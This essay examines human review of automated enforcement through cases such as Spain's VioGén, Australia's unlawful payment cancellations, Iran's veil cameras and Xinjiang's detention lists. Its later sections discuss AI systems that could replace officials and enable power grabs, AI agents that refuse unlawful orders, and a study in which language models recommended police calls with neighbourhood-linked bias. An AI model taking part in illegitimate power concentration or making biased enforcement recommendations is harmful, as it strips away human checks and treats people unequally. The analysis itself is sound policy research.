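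Spanish police already have this problem. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. If all of them were at the medium level, which requires a reassessment every 30 days, the officer would have to do about five reassessments each working day, on top of the patrols and court visits. Computer Weekly reports that the British tag-review tool handled more than 1,700 quarterly reviews in 80 days of 2023, or over 21 a day. How long caseworkers could spend on each review depends on how many of them shared the work.

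Attention also drops as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing recommendations is a different task, but something similar probably happens. If so, improving a system from 80 errors in 1,000 to 10 would reduce the total number that get through, but the reviewer would be less likely to catch each remaining error, leaving the person it affects with less protection.

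Martínez Cristóbal thinks that officials defer mainly because of blame. They have to answer alone for a mistaken override, but can point to the protocol if they followed the system. This is convincing for a prison officer who wants to give leave to a prisoner with a high score. It fits VioGén badly, because nobody there loses a career for raising a woman's risk level, so fear of blame ought to produce many overrides. Workload explains the low number of overrides better, since each raise creates patrols and reassessments that the officer's own unit has to carry out. Officers may also mostly agree with the system.

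### Whether oversight makes bad systems respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person supervises them. Research gives little reason to think that people can do this reliably, so the requirement leaves most of the danger in place while giving governments a reason to use the algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person supervising the algorithm instead of those who bought or designed it.

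The case of Angela Lipps fits this account closely. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after a face-recognition program picked her out. She had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time, but she was in jail until 24 December. The program's manufacturer said that "independent corroboration" by trained officers was required, a statement that protects the manufacturer even if officers don't corroborate the match.

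A 2015 Spanish statute requires oversight arrangements, including audits, for automated administrative acts, but Eticas points out that this applies only where no human takes part. If an officer spends even a few seconds confirming the risk level VioGén assigns, the rule doesn't apply.

One could object that Green's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed bad scores, and a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm. Green could answer that an authority rarely knows in advance whether its own reviewers will do as well.

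Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also give someone a hearing, take responsibility, or slow the process down. For these reasons, an official who meets the man on bail and listens to him may still be worth having, even if the official predicts no better than the software. The reasons apply much less to an official who has three minutes to review the case and never sees him.

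Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that the people who oversee AI are fallible, as democratic officials have always been. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and make them give reasons, and Laux would treat AI overseers the same way. On this view, Green has shown that a lone reviewer is a poor safeguard but has not settled whether a better arrangement would work.

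Green would make an agency show, before it adopts a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works in practice, and then submit both claims to public approval. He does not want to remove the human and keep the algorithm. This seems the right burden of proof, but it would be hard to meet for most of the systems described so far, because their operators have published no test of the reviewers.

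### How to test a review

The most direct test is to plant errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records who notices. An authority could mix invented cases with deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work, and intercept them before they affected anyone.

If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 66% to 90%. Ten planted errors would be too few, because catching eight of them is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and have rejected 30 recommendations that really were wrong, there were probably about 50 such recommendations, and 20 got through. This estimate works only if the planted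 errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so someone who knows the work has to write them.

Planted errors do not show how often reviewers reject good recommendations. To measure this, a second official should decide a random sample of the cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first official's answer. The Home Office checks IPIC once a year using a random sample of data from each rule, but this tests the rules, and IPIC could get a perfect result even if every caseworker clicked "accept" without reading.

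Accepting the system's choice should take as much effort as rejecting it, with the same number of clicks, the same demand for reasons and the same period for changing one's mind. Eticas recommends that officers add a justification to every VioGén score, whichever way they decide, but in a busy office they would probably write a stock phrase. Agudo makes the better suggestion that people state their decision "before seeing what the A.I. thinks". An authority that cannot do this for every case could require it for one in ten, chosen at random, and compare those decisions with the rest. If officials who decide first disagree with the system 20% of the time, and officials who see its answer first disagree 5% of the time, the difference measures how much seeing the answer first influences their decisions.

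Review time is easy to measure, since the software already records when an official opens and closes a file. A median of 40 seconds for a 30-page file shows that officials usually aren't reading enough to decide for themselves. A long review time is weaker evidence that they are, because an official may leave a file open while doing something else.

Reviewers also need evidence that the system did not use. A caseworker who checks IPIC's recommendation against the Home Office record will confirm any mistake in the record, and Privacy International notes thousands of past cases in which the department's records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. In Spain, forensic staff who assess a woman some days after the police sometimes reach a different result. Martínez Garay's interviews suggest this is because she may be less frightened by then and able to explain more. In Lipps's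 case, the missing evidence was proof of where she had been, which the police could have looked for before arresting her.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to choose a measure that the tool does not list, such as ending the monitoring, which the British tag tool left out. An authority can test this by planting a case whose right measure is not listed and checking whether any reviewer chooses it.

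## Measures that take effect without any official

Many measures take effect without an official reviewing them. The Dutch speed-camera fine has as strong a case for full automation as any measure, because the law fixes the amount, an instrument measures the only fact that matters, and the authority can refund the money if the fine was wrong.

The Dutch rule on traffic fines had to be simple enough to apply without an official. A photograph of a number plate often does not show who was driving, so the law makes the car's registered owner pay, even if someone else was driving.

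### Speed cameras

Speed cameras also seem to prevent crashes. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Cecilia Wilson and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies. All 28 that counted crashes found fewer near the cameras after they were installed, in most cases by 14% to 25%. The true effect may be smaller, because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and crashes would probably fall after an unusually bad year even without a camera. *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Cheng Keat Tang, 2017) studied British sites and found 17% to 39% fewer accidents within 500 metres of a camera. It also found signs of more crashes beyond about 1.5 kilometres, perhaps because drivers sped up again.

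A driver can check a speeding fine with simple arithmetic. Many cameras take two photographs half a second apart. If lines painted on the road show that the car moved 10 metres in that time, it was travelling at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour.

Errors can still be common. In 2012 Daniel Doty received a $40 ticket in Baltimore for driving 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. A police officer had approved the ticket, although the camera's video showed Doty's car stopped at a red light. Luke Broadwater and Scott Calvert reported in The Baltimore Sun in 2014 that a confidential audit had put the cameras' error rate at more than 10%, while city officials had claimed it was below a quarter of 1%.

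The case for leaving officials out depends on which of those figures is true. Suppose an authority sends out a million €100 fines a year. If one in 1,000 is wrong, innocent drivers are charged €100,000. Checking every fine for two minutes would take about 20 full-time officials, who would still miss some of the errors. The money would be better spent on calibration and a quick appeal. At Baltimore's error rate, 100,000 drivers would be wrongly charged €10 million, and the authority should not send out those fines even if an official reviews them. An authority that wants to automate therefore needs an error rate from someone other than the company that runs the cameras.

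The penalty must also stay small. Under the traditional Dutch rules, an unpaid fine rose by half after the first deadline and then doubled, so €100 became €300. This could happen just because a letter went to an old address. Each increase is as automatic as the original fine, but by then the person's real problem may be debt or illness, which cameras don't record.

### Cameras that interpret a picture

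Software that detects drivers using phones has to interpret photographs taken through the windscreen. In November 2023 Tim Hansen, a Dutch IT worker, received a €380 fine for holding a phone at the wheel. He looked up the photograph and saw himself scratching his head with an empty hand. Dutch police are supposed to look at each picture before a fine goes out, so an officer had apparently made the same mistake as the software. Hansen, who had worked on image recognition, suggested that the developers had trained the software on too few pictures of people with an empty hand near their ear.

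The base rate also affects how many of a camera's flags are right. In a 2019 trial in New South Wales, cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and caught more than 100,000 drivers using a phone, about 1.2%. Suppose the software detects 90% of phone users and wrongly flags one in 200 other drivers. Then about 69% of its flags are right. If the cameras deter people until only one driver in 1,000 uses a phone, about 15% of the same software's flags are right. As a camera programme deters more drivers, it therefore needs either better software or more human checking.

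Even a careful look at the picture can't always settle whether a driver was holding a phone, because a dark rectangle in the hand could be a wallet. Under the bill that introduced the cameras in New South Wales, courts would have to presume that the object was a phone unless the driver proved otherwise. This makes the rule easier to automate by shifting the risk of error to the driver. Hansen could show that his hand was empty, but a driver who was holding a wallet may have no way to prove it.

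### Australia's cancelled payments

In Australia, officials kept sending cases into an automated process after parliament changed the law governing it. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to meet other obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and a separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the two agencies came to unlawfully cancel payments for more than two years.

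A job seeker who keeps missing obligations collects demerit points, goes through two assessments of whether they can meet the requirements, and then enters a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, Services Australia can cancel the payment, and the person has to reapply and wait four weeks. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, cancellation usually happens at a person's eighth failure.

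For each cancellation, a Services Australia officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure in the computer, which then cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the authority "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". After that, an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure. For example, someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up in the afternoon may have no reasonable excuse, but losing a month's income would be too harsh a penalty.

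Nobody changed the software or told the officers to ask the new question. DEWR believed that the amendment merely reflected existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and its lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would involve and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later, and DEWR recorded that no effects on Services Australia had come up. Later quality checks also missed the error because they compared the software with the department's business rules, which had not changed either.

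DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, after the agencies had made 985 of them, affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. That finding is not a court ruling, but DEWR now also calls the decisions unlawful.

The department's own review gives a rough idea of how much difference an official's discretion could have made. Staff checked the records that existed at the time of each decision and recommended repayment in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, because the decision had been made without considering relevant information in those records. An official who had weighed that information might still have cancelled some of those payments.

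These penalties were also much harder to undo than a speeding fine. The recommended repayments averaged about A$1,440, roughly four weeks of the basic benefit for someone with a partner. That benefit is below the poverty line, so a refund years later may come long after an eviction. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of those using the employment service. It also found that 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness, though the two groups may overlap.

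In December 2025 the government promised to fund human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances, including any risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment. But DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) commits it to removing automation only "where required by law". Duggan, the department's secretary, expects cancellations for persistent failures to resume in early 2027, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026). Two other penalties restarted on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. One cancels the payments of people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and the other suspends the payments of people who refuse suitable work. The safeguards for digital decisions that parliament ordered the department to adopt in 2022 were still in draft.

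The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the penalties. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) says that the rules now back in force led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause, so the 964 people in the Ombudsman's reports may be a small part of the problem. It also says that automated systems kept suspending payments throughout the pause. A suspension is milder than a cancellation because the person can end it by getting back in touch, but a few days without payment can matter to someone with no savings. The Ombudsman recommended that people in the penalty zone ideally get five days to respond before their payment stops.

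### Veils, protesters and lists of suspects

Australia's parliament wanted more discretion than the software allowed. Some governments automate enforcement to control what people wear, say or believe, and in those cases the software may do exactly what the government wants.

In April 2023, seven months after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police, the Iranian police began using cameras to enforce compulsory veiling. If a camera recorded a woman in a car with her hair uncovered, the car's registered owner received a text message. Further offences could lead to an order to keep the car off the road, and then to impoundment. Amnesty International (2023) reported the police's figures for the first two months: almost a million warnings, 133,174 orders to keep a car off the road, 2,000 cars impounded and more than 4,000 repeat offenders referred to the courts.

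People still did part of the work. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that police and approved volunteers used an app called Nazer to enter a car's number plate, its location and the time of the supposed offence. The owner could then receive a text. So the person reporting often judged whether a woman's hair was showing. How often software made that judgment from camera images alone is not public. Officers also had to seize the cars, but going by the figures, they impounded only about one for every 500 warnings, so most of the enforcement took place without an officer in the street or a confrontation that passers-by could film.

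Iran's system is very similar to the Dutch speeding fine. In both, the rule is clear, a photograph can show the breach, the registered owner is responsible, and the first penalty is light. Iran's system is abusive because of the rule it enforces, and better cameras would make the abuse worse.

Moscow's metro uses a face-recognition system called Sfera. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the authorities introduced related technology as a way for passengers to pay, and that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said that police arrested them shortly before large holidays, before any protest had taken place.

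In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition and found that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. Officials chose whom to look for and officers made the arrest, but face recognition did the searching, which would otherwise have required a very large number of police at the barriers with photographs.

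In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on the region's mostly Muslim Uyghurs from checkpoints, phones, cameras and official records, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. According to a leaked bulletin in *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019), the platform produced 24,412 names in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", the government's term for internment camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention.

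So about two-thirds of the people on the lists were detained within days. Officials may have checked and cleared some of the remaining third, or they may just not have found everyone yet. Under another leaked bulletin, officials were to investigate users of a file-sharing app one by one and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training". An official who was unsure or busy would therefore detain the person.

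The grounds for detention were often trivial. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, most of whom the platform seems to have flagged. One woman was on it for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. Such decisions do not require advanced software. Sania and colleagues note that the platform collects data with sophisticated cameras but determines detentions with simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions.

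### Officials who refuse, stall or leak

All three governments still needed people to tow the cars, make the arrests and run the camps. If machines could do that work too, governments would no longer need the people who might have objected.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about seizing power. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. The report is about systems far more capable than those of early 2025, and its main concern is armies, but it also mentions surveillance and the targeting of political opponents by loyal AI in government. The case of Xinjiang suggests that this part of the danger can arise with less capable systems.

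*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model, Claude, applies the same idea to the model itself. It notes that people who grabbed power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, even if Anthropic gives the order. It compares this to how "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website).

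*'Absolutely No Mercy'* (Austin Ramzy and Chris Buckley, The New York Times, 2019) describes a real example of such an official, Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang. He built the camps as ordered, then quietly released more than 7,000 people, partly because he feared that mass detention would ruin the local economy and his career. The outside world knows about him and the weekly figures because somebody leaked the documents.

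The check can also be weak, as it was in this case. The party removed Wang from his post and prosecuted him. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over the campaign, and the detentions continued.

Most officials obey, even when they would face little penalty for refusing. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre of Jews, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to shoot eventually avoided doing so, but the battalion still killed some 1,500 people that day.

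Stopping a campaign by refusing to take part usually takes many more people than leaking it. If 1,000 of 10,000 officials refuse, 9,000 are left to make the arrests. For refusal to work, a large share of the officials must refuse together, or one of them must happen to control something vital. Harald Jäger, for example, was in charge at a crossing in the Berlin Wall in November 1989 and opened it without orders.

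A leak takes only one person. If each of *n* officials independently has a probability *q* of leaking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q*, the chance that any one official leaks, is one in 1,000, a campaign that needs 10,000 officials is practically certain to leak. If machines reduce the staff to ten, the chance of a leak falls to about 1%. Officials' decisions are not really independent, since they share the same fears and see the same propaganda, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. Officials' record of obedience is therefore a strong reason not to rely on them to refuse, but a much weaker reason not to rely on one of them to leak, and automation could remove both safeguards.

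Human discretion has also done a great deal of harm. Officials who can refuse a cruel order can also refuse to protect a minority, or exempt their friends from a fair law. A machine that follows the rules would do better than officials who act this way. The power to refuse matters most when the order itself is abusive, and no authority will identify such orders as abusive.

### Machines that refuse

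AI systems that replace officials might also be able to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even if their user orders it, as a conscientious employee would. They warn that without this safeguard, "AI henchmen" would do for anyone what a human assistant would be afraid to do, and they consider it especially important for agents that exercise government power. Forethought also recommends AI that follows the law.

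The proposal fits the Australian case well. An agent that compared its instructions with the amended statute could have noticed that the law allowed cancellation but did not require it, and stopped before the first unlawful cancellation. Many officials could have noticed this too, but each assumed someone else had checked.

Requiring an agent to follow the law would achieve very little in Iran, where appearing in public without a veil was an offence, so a law-following agent would have sent the texts. A government that controls its parliament can make most of its abuses lawful in advance. Claude's constitution tries to avoid this problem by having Claude consider whether power is legitimate, which depends on whether those who hold it gained it fairly, answer to courts and elections, and act openly. This test covers more cases, but it also requires a private company's model to judge a government.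 A model that wrongly refused to enforce an unpopular but fair law would be overruling voters, and it could do so in every office that used it.

It may also be unclear whether an AI agent should put the law or its orders first. Forethought imagines military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict. The same could easily happen with a police agent told to follow both the law and the chief's directives. Its behavior in a conflict would then depend on details of its training that perhaps nobody had examined.

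An AI agent may also lack the information to tell what it is taking part in. In Xinjiang, one program might match phone records, another sort names and a third print the list, and no single task would look like a crime. A human clerk doing one of these tasks would see no more of the operation at work, but would hear at home that neighbours had disappeared.

Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if they refuse an order, the authority can't pass the job to a more willing colleague, as the German commander could. But the authority has only one refusal to overcome, and it can buy a different model or retrain one whose weights are public until it complies. Companies that write such rules also make exceptions. Anthropic states that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A commentary published by the University of Oxford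 finds that the constitution does not clearly contain important human rights, including the right to liberty, which a detention order takes away.

A government already set on abuse would therefore not buy an agent that refuses, or would soon get rid of it. The safeguard could still matter in a country where an elected leader begins to go beyond the law after the agents are in place. Replacing or retraining them would take time and require engineers, some of whom might disclose what was happening. Forethought suggests that governments buy from several providers, which would add to the delay.

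For now, the agents would not replace officials who leak evidence of wrongdoing. Claude's constitution directs it to refuse openly but almost entirely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not yet trust its judgment about when that would be justified. This caution is sensible, since a model that deals with millions of people would make many false accusations even if it were rarely wrong. But it means that an office staffed by such agents could refuse an order without anyone outside finding out.

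Legislators could instead provide an authorised route by requiring every refusal by an enforcement agent to go automatically to a court or an ombudsman. In Australia, an agent with such a route could have reported the mismatch in April 2022, more than two years before DEWR told the Ombudsman in late November 2024.

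## The case for and against giving discretion to a machine

Australia's amended law did not settle whether losing a month's income was the right response to a missed appointment, so an agent that followed the law exactly would still have had to decide. Someone has to judge the question case by case, and people disagree about whether a machine ever should.

### What officials do with their freedom

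The argument for giving discretion to machines starts from evidence that officials can discriminate when they use theirs. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at ten miles an hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often record drivers at nine over as a favour. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount, and estimated that 42% of officers discriminated.

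Other favours depend on whom the driver knows. *We Have the Technology* describes police officers, their relatives and people in power as "largely immune from traffic enforcement". In New York, police unions issue courtesy cards, which officers give to friends and family to show if another officer stops them. Mathew Bianchi, an officer who ticketed card-holders anyway, said his superiors punished him for it. The city paid him $175,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit.

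Officials without any such motive also decide differently from one another. *Refugee Roulette* (Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Mullainathan, an economist who studies the courts, adds that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

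Bias in an official is hard to prove, because an auditor who suspects an officer of treating Black drivers harshly cannot replay a stop with a white driver. With a program, the auditor can run 10,000 old files twice, changing only the name or the neighbourhood, and count how often the measure changes. If the test shows bias, the authority can correct the program for everyone at once. In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino thinks that systems built to reduce variation between similar cases could be the best way to reach a reasonable level of impartiality.

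In *Discretionless Policing*, the American law professor Elizabeth Joh (2007) applied this reasoning to traffic enforcement. She proposed that cars transmit their speed and registration details and that a computer issue the tickets. Officers would then lose their usual excuse for stopping a driver they suspected of something else. The proposal works only if the police also give up most of their own traffic enforcement, which Joh makes a condition. The Border Patrol, by contrast, uses plate readers to automate the choice of whom to suspect, while traffic stops remain available as a pretext.

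### What the bail study measured

The best-known evidence that a program can beat officials comes from bail hearings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to release a defendant before trial. State law allowed judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, then worked out what would have happened if the courts had jailed people in order of predicted risk.

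With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Either change could also have reduced racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released from this group failed to return to court.

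Critics of such comparisons point out that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For the two headline figures, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same predicted risk. But judges saw defendants in person and could act on things that were missing from the files the program used. If judges tended to jail people who were drunk and abusive in court, the jailed defendants were worse risks than their files suggested, and the program would have released some of them by mistake.

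The study gives a partial answer using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lenient judge and a stricter judge each see 100 similar defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 15 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the program jails the riskiest ten of the 90 | 80 | 9 |

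The program chose only among people the lenient judge had released, so the records show what each of them did. The stricter judge's ten extra detentions prevented three missed court dates, while the program's ten would have prevented six. The program also did better in this kind of comparison in New York. The test can show that the program is better at choosing whom to jail, but not that it would have been safe to release the people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the 41.9% figure deserves less trust.

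Bail is also an unusually easy decision for a machine. There are two main options, and a jailed defendant will almost certainly appear in court, so the choice depends mostly on the predicted risk, whereas the selection formula normally needs several numbers. Even for bail, the comparison left out a cheap measure, text-message reminders. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that these reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences.

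One program's success does not show that others work well. US courts have used a commercial tool called COMPAS to assess more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Bello y Villarino asks whether a system should have to outperform the average official, outperform the best officials, or just make as few errors as possible. Outperforming the average seems too low a standard for a system that replaces every official, because it would also replace the best ones.

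### 52 programmers and one speed limit

Even when a machine applies a single policy, someone has to write that policy. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues tested how much a simple law leaves to the programmer. They gave 52 programmers exact data on a car's speed and the speed limit, recorded during an hour-long commute, and asked each to work separately on a program that would issue speeding tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took a reading every second, ten minutes slightly over the limit would count as one offence in one program and 600 in another.

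The speed limit does not specify whether a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence, or whether its length should matter. It also sets no margin for error, although hills pushed the test car over the limit when its cruise control was set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

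Writing a rule in code therefore does not remove discretion. The experiment is weaker as an argument against automation, because anyone can compare the 52 programs. An authority could run them all on the same commute, discard the absurd ones and publish its choice. Fifty-two patrol officers with their own ideas of what counts as speeding may never find out that they differ. The researchers suggested open code and a body to set standards for it.

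### Laws that assume patchy enforcement

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) uses the same commute to make a broader argument. A typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day. Legislators wrote such laws assuming that enforcement takes work and that officers let small things go, but automation removes the work without changing the penalties.

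Their remedy is to conserve inefficiency deliberately. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that an authority that automates one of these should keep or add human judgment and delay in the others. If cameras detect offences, for example, a person should review the detections. Legal requirements can also preserve inefficiency, such as making police get authorisation before they fit a tracker to a car, even though they have the technical means to track any car.

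Hartzog and colleagues also think that a free society needs some room to break the law. Obedience means little if nobody can disobey, and civil disobedience is impossible if people are stopped before they break the law. The software developer Moxie Marlinspike made the argument more concretely in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013). Several American states banned gay sex until 2003. If the police had detected every offence, few people could have lived in a way that changed their neighbours' minds about the law.

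Joh also discusses the public's attachment to partial enforcement, but gives it less weight. People may like having a reasonable chance of getting away with speeding, but in her view that preference is not its own justification. An officer who has the discretion to let one driver go can also abuse it against another. She concedes that traffic laws exist to prevent dangerous driving, and that people see a difference between running a red light at a deserted rural junction and running one outside a school.

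On speeding, Joh has the better argument. If 500 tickets an hour is absurd, parliament can set a margin above the speed limit or limit tickets to one per trip. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) take a similar approach, proposing principles for "ideal" enforcement of traffic law now that automation could greatly increase the number of tickets. Relying on gaps in enforcement is worse, because the gaps aren't random. They favoured white drivers in Florida and people with the right card in New York.

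The case for patchy enforcement is much stronger where a law restricts how a minority lives or whether people may protest. The people harmed by such a law usually lack the votes to have leeway written into it. Automated enforcement is also unlikely to start everywhere at once, and in a later essay, *Automated Policing*, Joh expects automated decisions to reach heavily policed neighbourhoods first. Even an impartial program would then result in unequal treatment, because only some neighbourhoods would have it.

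### Mercy, and someone to blame

Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's complaint that no law can prescribe what is best for everybody, since people and circumstances keep changing. In their modern example, a repair crew forgets to take down a construction sign, so a robotic car drives along the motorway at 15 miles an hour. A ticketing program that read the same sign would flag thousands of drivers as offenders, whereas a patrol officer would see that the sign no longer had a purpose.

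Mercy goes further than this, because it spares someone the law was meant to punish. It is hard to automate almost by definition, because once a program spares every first offender who has a sick child, the exemption is a rule that people can claim. They might not mind, since a mother who keeps her driving licence is as well off under the rule as under an act of mercy, and she no longer depends on an official's mood.

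An authority could also automate most of a process and leave mercy to people. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a thought experiment about a state that sees everything, considers ways of preserving human mercy within automated criminal justice. One way would be to let officials reduce a machine's penalty but never increase it. Officers had this same power with the Florida discount and used it unequally, so an authority would have to record every reduction and check who received them.

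Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make certain judgments should themselves be open to being judged. A judge who sends someone to jail could in principle be jailed too, but a program could not, however accurate it was. This objection has real force for detention but almost none for a parking fine, because few people care whether whoever issues the fine could also receive one.

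Giving a machine discretion also raises the question of who answers for a bad decision. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Parliaments can question ministers and courts can question officers, but neither can hold a program responsible in the same way. Still, Australia's unlawful cancellations showed that putting a human in the process does not ensure that anyone answers for the decision. The Pope's principle also does not specify how much an overseer must do, and the evidence on human review gives little reason to trust an official's approval alone.

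People seem to care about human involvement for its own sake. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants to rate the fairness of imaginary government decisions, including some in predictive policing. Participants rated decisions made by a machine alone as the least fair, and those where a machine made a prediction and a person stayed closely involved as the most fair. Part of the difference came from beliefs about accuracy, which could change. Participants also rated purely human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other settings.

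### Whether language models change the argument

Most of these objections assume a machine that applies fixed rules or scores. A language model can read that the construction sign was out of date, take account of the sick child and write a letter explaining the result. This flexibility answers much of the complaint that rules cannot foresee every case, but it also undermines the best argument for using a machine, which is that it applies one policy to everyone.

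Early results were poor. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Shomik Jain, Dan Calacci and Ashia Wilson showed home-surveillance videos to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a crime, but the models almost always answered that there was none or that it was unclear. They still recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos. Other things being equal, some models recommended calling the police less often in mostly white neighbourhoods, although nobody had told them the neighbourhood's racial make-up. The skin tone of the people in the videos made no significant difference, so an audit of skin tone alone would have missed this disparity.

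Those models are long out of date, and newer ones follow the law much better. For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had earlier given to federal judges. They found that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. That is excellent for a bound decision but less clearly good for discretion, because some of the judges may have been bending the law towards what they thought was fair. In their earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2025), GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while human judges had done the opposite. Prompts meant to make GPT-4o take sympathy into account mostly failed.

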